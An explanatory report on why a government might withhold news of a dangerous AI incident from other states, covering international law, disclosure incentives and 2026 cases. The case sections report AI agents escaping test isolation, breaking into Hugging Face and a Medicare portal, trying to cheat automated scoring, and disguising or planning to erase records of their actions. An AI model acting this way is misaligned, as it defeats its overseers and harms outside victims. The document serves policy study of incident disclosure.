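# Why a government might hide a dangerous AI incident from other states

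## What is a dangerous AI incident, and must a government tell other states about it?

An AI incident is an event in which the development or use of an artificial intelligence system does harm or comes close to doing it. Most incidents concern only a company, its customers and perhaps a regulator. A few matter to other countries, because an AI system can act across borders through the internet or because the event changes what a rival state can do. A government that learns of such an event must decide whether to tell other states, and if so which ones, how soon and in how much detail. There is no public evidence that any state has hidden a major AI incident from others. The reasons to think a state might do so come from smaller incidents, the history of other state secrets, and argument.

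The systems at issue are mostly frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines, where the developer cannot monitor it.

### Three kinds of event

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside its operators' authority and they cannot promptly stop it. For example, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself) might escape a test environment and keep working from rented servers abroad. Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of a model's weights by a state, a company, criminals or an insider, as when an employee passes an unreleased model to a foreign intelligence service. A capability surprise is the discovery that a model can do something important that its developers or governments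 had not expected. A laboratory might find in routine testing that its new model can break a cipher that banks and armies rely on.

Only weight theft has a fairly clear definition. Definitions of loss of control differ. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), reserves the term for failures of human oversight with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". *AI Loss of Control Risk*, by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), applies it when the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what the system does. The paper also describes a much broader definition in a US Senate bill of September 2025, S. 2938, which includes systems that behave contrary to human instruction or operate beyond their intended scope. Read literally, that could include a coding assistant that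 deletes the wrong folder.

The disagreement can affect whether a government reports an incident. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, so officials can sincerely believe that nothing reportable has happened.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for sorting incidents into those that need no international response, those that call for an alert to other countries, and those that states must handle together. Theft of model weights and loss of developer control automatically go into the top category, even if no one has yet been harmed. So does a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Other unexpected capabilities do not. When the researchers applied the criteria to ten documented incidents, a case of "strategic misalignment"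 by an autonomous agent called only for an alert.

### Degrees of silence

A government can conceal an incident fully, so that no outsider learns of it from official sources. It can delay disclosure until it has contained the damage or finished an investigation, and during that time outsiders cannot distinguish the delay from concealment. It can also disclose partially, by telling only some states or sharing only some of the facts.

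A government may tell the public, allies, rivals and international bodies different amounts about an incident, but what it tells one audience can reach another. Rivals can read any public announcement, and an ally could pass on what it was told in confidence. A notification is a message from one government to another that an incident has happened, as distinct from a public announcement or a company's report to its regulator.

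Existing treaties allow such gradations. Under the international rules on disease outbreaks, a government reports to the World Health Organization (WHO), which generally does not share the report with all other states until it declares an international emergency. The treaty on nuclear accidents lets a government mark the information it sends as confidential.

### What international law asks

No general treaty requires states to warn one another of dangers that begin in their territory. The existing duties to warn come from a 1949 court judgment, a codification that never became a treaty, and agreements on particular hazards.

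The judgment concerned British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel on 22 October 1946. The International Court of Justice (1949) concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. Albania therefore had to notify shipping of the minefield and warn the approaching warships, and it did neither. The Court derived the duty from "elementary considerations of humanity", from the freedom of maritime communication, and from every state's obligation not to knowingly let its territory be used to violate the rights of other states.

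Albania's duty to warn depended on what it knew and how much time it had. The Court reasoned that if the minelayers had come only the night before, a general notice to shipping might have been impossible. But a lookout post reported the British ships at about one o'clock, almost two hours before the first explosion, which left ample time to warn them directly. Afterwards, in two telegrams to the United Nations that November, Albania's government protested about the British navy but did not complain that anyone had mined its waters. The first telegram did not mention the mines at all. The Court took this as a sign that Albania had known of the minelaying and wanted to keep the circumstances secret.

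The grounds of humanity and territory are not specific to the sea. A government that knows an AI system in one of its data centres is breaking into foreign hospitals, and says nothing, is in roughly the same position as Albania was. This argument by analogy works far better for loss of control than for the other two kinds of event. A state whose company has had its model weights stolen is itself a victim, and the danger to others depends on what the thief does next. A capability surprise may not have violated anyone's rights. Knowledge would also be harder to prove, because no one can run on a server the kind of test the Court's experts ran in Albania. The nearest mine lay 500 metres from the coast, and the experts sent a blacked-out boat past on a moonless night to confirm that people at an observation post could see and hear it.

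The closest thing to a general rule is the International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), a set of draft articles by a UN body of legal experts. Under Article 17, a state must notify, "without delay and by the most expeditious means", any state likely to suffer from an emergency, and share all relevant information it has. The Commission (2001) explained in its commentary that "without delay" means as soon as the state learns of the emergency.

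Article 14 lets a state withhold information vital to national security or to industrial secrets. For a frontier model, that could cover nearly everything of interest, but the state must still give as much information as it can, including a general description of the risk and the type and extent of the possible harm. The Commission presented Article 14 as an exception to the articles on routine exchange of information, and did not include the emergency duty among those articles. But the text of Article 14 does not contain that limit, so a government could argue that the exception applies in emergencies too.

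Article 1 limits the articles to activities that risk significant harm abroad "through their physical consequences", so they cover AI only if it poses that kind of risk. Some of the commentary favours a broad reading. The Commission declined to attach a list of hazardous activities, partly because new technology would soon make it outdated. It also accepted that an activity can become legally hazardous when new knowledge exposes a weakness in it, which is much like what happens in a capability surprise.

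But the commentary on "physical consequences" suggests that the articles don't cover some AI incidents. The harm must follow from a physical quality of the activity, "in response to a natural law", and not from somebody's later decision. In the Commission's example of a weapons stockpile, the articles cover the risk that it explodes but not the risk that its owner goes to war. By that test, they almost certainly don't cover the misuse of stolen model weights. Loss of control is arguable, because software that shuts down a foreign power station does physical damage, though hardly by a law of nature. A government that wanted to stay silent could use this test to justify it.

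A government could add that the articles on preventing transboundary harm are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly's *Allocation of loss in the case of transboundary harm* (2006) records that the International Law Commission had recommended that states turn them into one. Pemmaraju (2023), who was the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the Assembly took note of the draft.

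The duty to report nuclear accidents is binding and precise. States adopted the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA's) *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986) five months after the Chernobyl disaster, and it has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* page. Parties must notify the states at risk "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, and keep a contact point available at all times. But the duty applies only to listed facilities and activities, such as reactors and the transport of nuclear fuel, and only where radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that matter for safety. A state "may" report other nuclear accidents. If an AI system wrecked a reactor, the convention would apply, but the government would have to tell its neighbours about the radiation and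 its cause, not about the AI system's other activities.

The International Health Regulations work in a similar way for disease. They bind 196 states, according to the WHO's announcement *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). Article 6 requires a government to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing any event that may be an international health emergency, according to the amended wording in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024). Governments must report even a single case of a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, and Gomez and colleagues based their own immediate triggers on that list. But Article 2 limits the regulations to the international spread of disease. If someone used an AI model to engineer a pathogen, a government would have to report the outbreak but not the model's role in it.

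### The state of AI agreements

No AI treaty appears to require a government to tell other states about a dangerous AI incident. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that many existing initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. Their survey includes the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention, whose declared subjects are human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

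Governments moved somewhat closer to a duty to tell each other about incidents in the autumn of 2026. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). On 9 November nine governments, including those of France, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The declaration addresses timely sharing of information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents", between governments as well as between companies. But the signatories only "recognize the value" of this sharing, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Neither the United States nor China signed. Those two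 have the US–China alert channel, which began as an American proposal (Associated Press, *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says*, 2026).

The binding rules on AI incidents require companies to report to regulators, and even these rules have wide gaps. Gomez and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier models, SB 53, mostly require a report only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, a theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, bodily injury or property damage. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The incident was reportable under the EU act, but Herbosch (2026) warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that later incidents may not be. California officials said the break-in fell below their threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving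 Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. A government may therefore never learn of an incident through official channels, and under the Corfu Channel reasoning, a state that does not know of a danger has no duty to warn others.

### Why an AI incident is easier to hide

Radioactive material drifts, and anyone downwind with a detector can find it. The nuclear convention requires states to report measurable data, including the quantity and height of the release, the weather that will carry it, and the results of environmental monitoring. An AI incident releases no material that other states could detect in this way. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. A capability surprise may exist only as test results on a company's machines.

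Most of the evidence sits with that company. Somani and colleagues found that detecting a loss of control relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) observe that companies now decide how, when and what to report. Gomez and colleagues note that even the developer may see its model's weights leave but not the harm that follows elsewhere. A government that wants to hide an incident may need only one firm to stay silent. In an epidemic, by contrast, the WHO can act on information from sources other than the government concerned. If that government refuses the WHO's help and the risk is grave enough, the WHO should share what it knows with other states. No international body has that role for AI.

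The effects of a loss of control can also look like ordinary hacking. GovAI lists recent cases in which AI agents infiltrated outside companies and tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project, and a human criminal could have done either. The framework by Gomez and colleagues first tests whether AI played a causal role in an incident, and excludes the incident if it did not. A government could therefore admit to a cyberattack without disclosing that no person had ordered it.

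That disguise can fail because the victims keep their own records. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. A foreign company that finds an intruder in its systems has no duty to keep the intrusion secret for the government of the country where it began. Of these events, a loss of control that spreads across a border is probably the hardest to hide. Thefts and capability surprises are probably the easiest, because they need not leave any trace on foreign machines.

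## Who was told about the AI incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where researchers share models and datasets. A month earlier, another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government data portal, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until September. Both incidents were losses of control, and companies reported both. There is no public evidence that the US government notified any other state about either one.

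| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | 19 June, Australian time |
| Detection | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, 19 July | OpenAI, by 12 August |
| Attribution to OpenAI's agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| Notice to the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Notice to governments | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July | The victim was a government agency |
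| Publication | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 24 September |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to test its models' full ability to exploit software flaws. During the test, the agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. They found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could cheat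 it.

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes earlier signs of trouble. In May, an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the tests, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop them. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. They took the server offline, and testing resumed two days later. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know what the agents' messages to each other meant, so a government could hardly have fully understood what was happening at that stage.

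The agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, stated that an autonomous agent system had carried out the entire attack. The company did not know which model was behind it, and had reported the attack to law enforcement. People familiar with the investigation, cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, said that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had received an alert. If they are right, the US government knew that an unidentified AI system had attacked an American company before OpenAI knew that the system was its own.

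On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later OpenAI's monitoring detected unusual activity on its own network, which nobody at first connected with the breach. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and that its own investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server. The companies identified the attacker by sharing what they had found. This might not have happened between companies in rival states, where the attack could have looked like the work of a government.

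OpenAI made its role public the next day. Its technical report lists the outsiders who took part in its initial response, including lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike and the maker of the compromised server software. The list includes no government, though OpenAI may still have told one. But the US government could have known about OpenAI's role for only about a day before everyone else did, so the case provides little evidence about whether it would have kept such a secret.

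The first account was also incomplete. In its post of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models had been looking for the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the models were mostly trying to understand the scoring. A week later, OpenAI added that its agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. By the end of July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report on the attack, according to Fortune (2026). The detailed history of the missed warnings followed in August. A government that wanted the full facts before notifying anyone would have waited about five weeks.

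Most of the dates on which OpenAI learned things come from OpenAI itself. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and examined what the agents did, not how the company detected or handled the incident. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and had the right to remove non-public information from their report. The investigators said that some of their drafting and editing decisions were influenced by a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stood by their findings.

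### The Medicare portal

At around four or five in the morning on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The agent had been researching medical spending, and had already tried and failed to obtain non-public data from a government health institute. It retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal, but OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. The agent reached four Australian government systems in all, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

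On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, published a notice about the break-in at Hugging Face. An agent from the same company had entered one of Australia's own systems five weeks earlier, but nobody in the Australian government appears to have noticed, and the directorate did not hear about it until September.

OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing old training and testing runs after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had a written record by 12 August, but the company did not tell Australia for another 29 days. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it had meant to give the agencies a detailed account at the end of its investigation, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. This is a common and fairly innocent reason for delay, but the Australian government did not know there was anything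 to ask about until the email arrived.

The notice was an email to an inbox where members of the public can report security flaws. It arrived at 2.42am on 10 September, and staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw it in a daily check almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Signals Directorate the same day. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. There were no permanent contact points like those under the nuclear accident convention. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned the breach when they met earlier that month.

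Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September after telephoning Altman, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). That report dates the intrusion to July, but the documents tabled in parliament date it to June. Albanese also described the incident in a speech at the United Nations, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026). Other governments could therefore hear about it directly from Australia.

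The Australian government kept the matter to itself for two weeks before the announcement. The tabled messages show that staff worried OpenAI would go public before the government was ready. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing on 22 September. This is the best documented case from 2026 of a government deciding when to reveal an AI incident. The delay was short, and officials seem to have wanted to understand the breach and control its announcement rather than hide it. But Australia was the victim of a foreign system, so it had much less to lose by disclosing the breach than the United States would have had.

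Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI. There is no public evidence that the US government knew before the Australian government did, though it could have found out at any time in the four weeks after 12 August. It also had reason to ask OpenAI about foreign victims, because OpenAI had publicly admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack and added on 28 July that its agents had got into a few accounts on outside services during other tests. It is not publicly known whether US officials asked, or what OpenAI told them if they did. If they knew and did not warn an ally, that would be the first known case of a government hiding a dangerous AI incident from another state, but nothing so far supports that conclusion.

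### Did the law require a report?

OpenAI may have had no legal duty in the United States to report the Hugging Face break-in to anyone. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Law and AI, examines the three state laws that require developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all define such incidents in the same words. Three of the four kinds of incident they list require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. None of those three applied to the break-in.

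The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also happen outside a test designed to produce it and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought the break-in arguably met the testing condition, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They were less sure about deception, since in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The catastrophic risk condition seemed the hardest to meet, because the attack had injured no one and cost little.

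Evidence published a month later makes deception easier to show. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated, agents had disguised some of their commands, though only on a small scale. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring system would read those records, so they were trying to fool part of their developer's own process. But this does not settle the question of catastrophic risk, and a company that preferred not to report could still rely on that uncertainty. The Medicare breach would probably fall even further below California's threshold than the break-in did, because the agent acted on a much smaller scale and the information it obtained was, in Marles's words, "not particularly sensitive".

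Even a report under these laws would not have helped other countries much, because it need contain little more than a date and a short summary, and it would go to a state government rather than the federal government or another country. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws even restrict the sharing of what officials learn from companies' assessments of their internal models. They want developers to report loss of control and the theft of models before any harm occurs. They also want the United States to exchange selected information with close allies. The EU's AI Act already allows European authorities to share confidential information with other countries that have signed confidentiality agreements with them.

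Congress responded quickly to the break-in, though it had passed nothing by the end of July. On 23 July members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give federal officials emergency powers over some AI systems, and the FRONTIER Act, which includes incident reporting. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, Buie-Moltz quotes Timothy Laseter, a business professor, who warned that companies might hide their failures if reporting them automatically led to punishment or a shutdown. A reporting law would therefore give a government more to tell other states only if companies complied.

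### Company silence and state silence

Companies sometimes stay silent about incidents. Earlier in 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, and OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks. In September OpenAI announced a new framework for tracking and disclosing unauthorised behaviour by its models, ABC News reported.

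This does not mean that any government was hiding such incidents. To hide one, officials must know about it and choose to say nothing, and there is no public evidence that US officials knew about the German wiki before Reuters did. A government could deliberately avoid learning about incidents, for instance by setting a high threshold for reports, but nothing in the 2026 cases shows that this was the motive for the American thresholds.

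One government body, Britain's AI Security Institute, disclosed that agents had taken unauthorised actions during its own tests of frontier models, Cai reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. One agent had created fake online identities to get into secure systems. The institute was responsible for the tests, so it was admitting a problem in its own work. But the models came from two American companies, and Britain had no technological lead to protect by keeping quiet. A government whose leading company had built the model might find disclosure much harder.

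Nobody has caught a state hiding a major AI incident, but this is weak evidence that no state has done so, because successful concealment leaves no public record. The Medicare case suggests that an incident can easily stay hidden even when nobody tries to conceal it. A government did not know for 84 days that an AI agent had broken into its own system, and it found out because OpenAI, the company responsible, went through its old records and then sent an email. If OpenAI had not done this, the breach might still be unknown. Hugging Face caught its intruders within days, so victims can expose an incident, but they don't do so reliably.

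The 2026 cases are even weaker evidence about stolen model weights and unexpected capabilities, because those incidents may have no foreign victim who would notice them. The cases also come from countries where reporters could find employees willing to talk and an Australian senator could obtain the government's messages. In a country with a controlled press and closely supervised companies, a smaller share of incidents would become public.

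## What would a report reveal about a state's capabilities and weaknesses?

A government that warns another state about an AI incident has to describe it, and a rival may learn from the description how capable the reporting state's AI systems are, how closely anyone watches them and how quickly the state can respond. Coe and Vaynman (2019) note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that even voluntary reports can let the reader infer things the sender never meant to disclose.

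### A notice, line by line

Suppose a government sent a rival this notice:

> On 3 March an AI agent belonging to a company in our country escaped from a test environment through an unknown flaw in common server software. It ran for 19 days on rented computers in three countries before anyone noticed. The company stopped it by cancelling the stolen passwords it was using. At its peak it used about 400 advanced AI chips.

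The rival learns from the escape that the company has a model that can find and use a previously unknown flaw. If none of the company's public models could have done this, the company is probably testing something stronger in private. The rival also learns that the flaw exists and roughly where it is, so its own hackers can look for it before the software's maker repairs it. If the agent had belonged to an intelligence service, the notice would also disclose what that service uses AI for. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) points out that governments have strategic reasons to conceal such uses, and that their suppliers have commercial and contractual reasons to say little.

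The 19 days show how long the agent could work without human help and how poorly the company watched it. A human intruder who behaved the same way could perhaps have stayed as long. Real disclosures also contain such details. For example, the emails that Australia's government tabled after the Medicare breach show how slowly a security warning moved through its offices, which would be useful to anyone planning an attack.

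The cancelled passwords suggest that the company had no direct way to switch the agent off. Cancelling them might not have stopped an agent that had opened its own accounts. If a secret government tool had stopped the agent, naming the tool would help the rival design systems or hacking operations that avoid it. If a foreign victim had stopped the agent by chance, the rival would learn that the state's own defences had failed.

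A specialist may learn the most from the number of chips reported. A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it, and manufacturers publish how much memory each type of chip has. If a rival can count the agent's copies from their traffic, it can estimate how many chips each copy needs, which puts an upper limit on the model's size. It can then work out roughly how many copies the reporting state could run in its known data centres. A Chinese notice might also show that a company had chips that American export controls forbid it to buy.

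Leaving a detail out of a report can still reveal information. If a government gives the number of chips in one notice and omits it from the next, a rival may guess that the number has become sensitive. Never giving the number would be safer.

To protect itself, the rival needs to know only which flaw the agent used, which addresses it operated from and how far back to search its own records. It has little use for the number of chips, so the sender can omit that figure and the warning will work almost as well. The flaw is harder to share because it is the most useful item for defence but can be used in attacks until someone repairs it. A report of stolen weights may also expose the intelligence source that detected the theft.

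### Strengths that work only in secret

How much these inferences harm the state depends on what the rival can do with them. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) studies "clandestine capabilities", military capabilities that lose much of their value once an adversary knows about them. Their earlier essay, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), contrasts a new tank, which still works after the enemy learns of it, with a method of disabling missiles through a flaw in their electronics, which stops working once the enemy repairs the flaw. However, keeping a capability secret also prevents it from deterring anyone.

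*Conceal or Reveal?* argues that revealing such capabilities can benefit a state in a long peacetime competition, contrary to the common view that states have little reason to do so. The benefit depends on whether the state could replace the capability with something else and how effectively the adversary is likely to respond. States tend to hide a capability that is irreplaceable and easy to counter, and are more willing to reveal one that they could replace or that the adversary would be slow to counter.

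During the Cold War, the United States hid some intelligence capabilities and revealed others. In the 1960s it became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and kept this secret for fear that the Soviet navy would develop countermeasures, such as quieter submarines. A spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviet navy developed countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover some of the ability. In 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepts of Soviet air defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about the attack. Green and Long suggest that the administration could accept exposing the interception method because it was useful but hardly unique, and because the Soviet air defence forces would probably have resisted an expensive overhaul of their communications.

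A state can also reveal what a capability does and hide how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it let the Soviets learn that stealth was real but fed them false technical information. *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020), a review of Green and Long's article, recommends this approach and objects to treating concealing and revealing as the only two options.

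Applied to AI, the theory implies that governments will prefer vague warnings to precise ones. A rival that learns a foreign model can find unknown software flaws cannot repair them all, because it does not know where they are. If it learns of a particular flaw, it may be able to repair it within days. A government that wants to use its AI for espionage therefore has more reason to hide the flaw described in the notice above than the escape, even though the recipient most needs to know about the flaw.

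The theory fits less well when an incident exposes a weakness. Green and Long explain why states reveal their strengths, and a government is unlikely to deter anyone by admitting that a company lost control of its system. Whether to disclose a weakness depends more on how long the state needs to fix it and how long a rival would need to exploit it. If the company can improve its monitoring in two weeks, the government has a reason to wait two weeks, but not to stay silent for good. If nobody knows how to fix the weakness, the government's reason to stay silent could last indefinitely.

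### How much openness it takes to reassure a rival

Sometimes the sender also has to convince the other state of something, for example that the escape was an accident or that the agent is no longer running. Coe and Vaynman explain why this can be impossible between rivals. Their model concerns arms control. One state might secretly build weapons, and another wants to be sure that it does not. The first state will keep to an agreement only if

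δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the probability that the other state detects an attempt to arm that has not yet succeeded, λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds in a given period, and k is what an attempt costs. G is how much better off the state would be after success than after punishment. S is the value the agreement creates by sparing both states the cost of arming or conflict, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the most the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Better monitoring raises τ and therefore the left side, so the state would cheat if monitoring fell below a certain level.

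Monitoring also has an upper limit, because inspections and reports reveal other things, such as the weak points of a military base. Past that limit, the watching state would gain more by using what it has learned to attack or build up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. If the minimum monitoring needed to detect cheating is above the limit, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security.

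In several major failures of arms control, states resisted inspections because they feared what the inspections would reveal. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed that the United States would exploit them to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the rest of the world, and this contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections for fear that they would reveal its military weaknesses. Limits on the largest warships were more successful because states could verify them through espionage.

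The trade-off is worse when what must be inspected is close to other secrets. A frontier model's weights, its training methods and perhaps some military work may be on the same computers as the evidence of an accident. To prove that an agent escaped by accident, a company might have to let inspectors examine its logs, its tests and the model itself. Some Chinese experts already worry that joint model testing could become a way to spy on Chinese AI companies, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a commentary by a participant in unofficial talks between the two countries. China would probably refuse deep inspection of a model's internals, but promises about the model may be hard to verify without it.

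Technology might eventually ease the problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to check how a data centre uses its chips without exposing the models that run on them. For example, devices could record power use or the data passing between chips, for confidential analysis. Many of these technologies do not exist yet. The proposals also concern thousands of chips running for months, so the agent's operation in the hypothetical notice, with 400 rented chips over 19 days, would be too small for them.

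A plain warning avoids much of this difficulty because the recipient can often check it alone. If a government passes on the addresses that an escaped agent used, the other state can search its own records for them without sending inspectors. Coe and Vaynman's argument therefore applies more to reassurance than to warning.

### Weaknesses that all frontier models share

In Coe and Vaynman's model, states always reach an agreement if openness does not change how either would fare in a conflict. Reporting an incident caused by a weakness common to all frontier models comes close to meeting this condition, because the rival learns about a danger in its own systems but gains little advantage over the reporting state. The reporting state may benefit too, since an accident in the rival's country could spread to the reporting state's networks.

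There is some evidence that Chinese and American models have similar weaknesses. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, ran its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled Anthropic's. Allies may even use the same models. Pozniak and Sania warn that governments with common suppliers or model families could suffer related failures, so a warning to an ally might protect both countries.

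But a shared weakness is a greater threat to the state that relies more on AI, and a state that can repair its models quickly may prefer to do so before it tells anyone. A government also has to know a good deal about its rival's models to be confident that they have the same weakness.

Singer suggests that the United States and China could discuss how to organise red teams, which are groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. In his view, they should share neither specialised knowledge in fields such as biology nor the prompts they use to extract sensitive data. Under the same limit, a government could report that a type of safeguard had failed without explaining how to defeat it.

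### Claude Mythos

The clearest public case of a capability surprise is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic later wrote that Mythos continued a trend it had long warned about, so the model may have surprised governments more than its developer. SecurityWeek noted that Fortune had revealed the model's existence less than two weeks before the announcement.

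Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it added about 150 more in over 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details that does not reveal them. When Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company already had them in April. A government could likewise send a hash of its full incident report to prove later that it had not changed its account, but the hash would not help the recipient defend itself in the meantime.

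Anthropic thus revealed an ability and hid the most dangerous details, much as Holmes recommends. Both of Green and Long's conditions favoured disclosure. The capability would not be unique for long, since Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and a rival could not quickly repair thousands of flaws it had not found. But a company made this choice, and the US government might have chosen differently. Each repair to common software protects both Chinese and American users, and may remove a flaw that American intelligence agencies could have used. Those agencies were soon discussing how such tools might help both friendly and hostile forces, according to Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* (2026).

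Washington tried both to protect American companies and to restrict the technology. The Treasury worked with the 11 largest banks to make sure they repaired their systems, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). The administration also considered requiring government review of new models before their release, according to *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, May 2026). In June the administration ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled them for all customers in response, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026). By October the company was offering a later Mythos model to qualifying security professionals.

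Beijing became more suspicious. According to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, Chinese officials saw Mythos as a potential cyber weapon and resented that Anthropic denied China access to it. They were also drafting options, including sanctions, in case Washington acted first.

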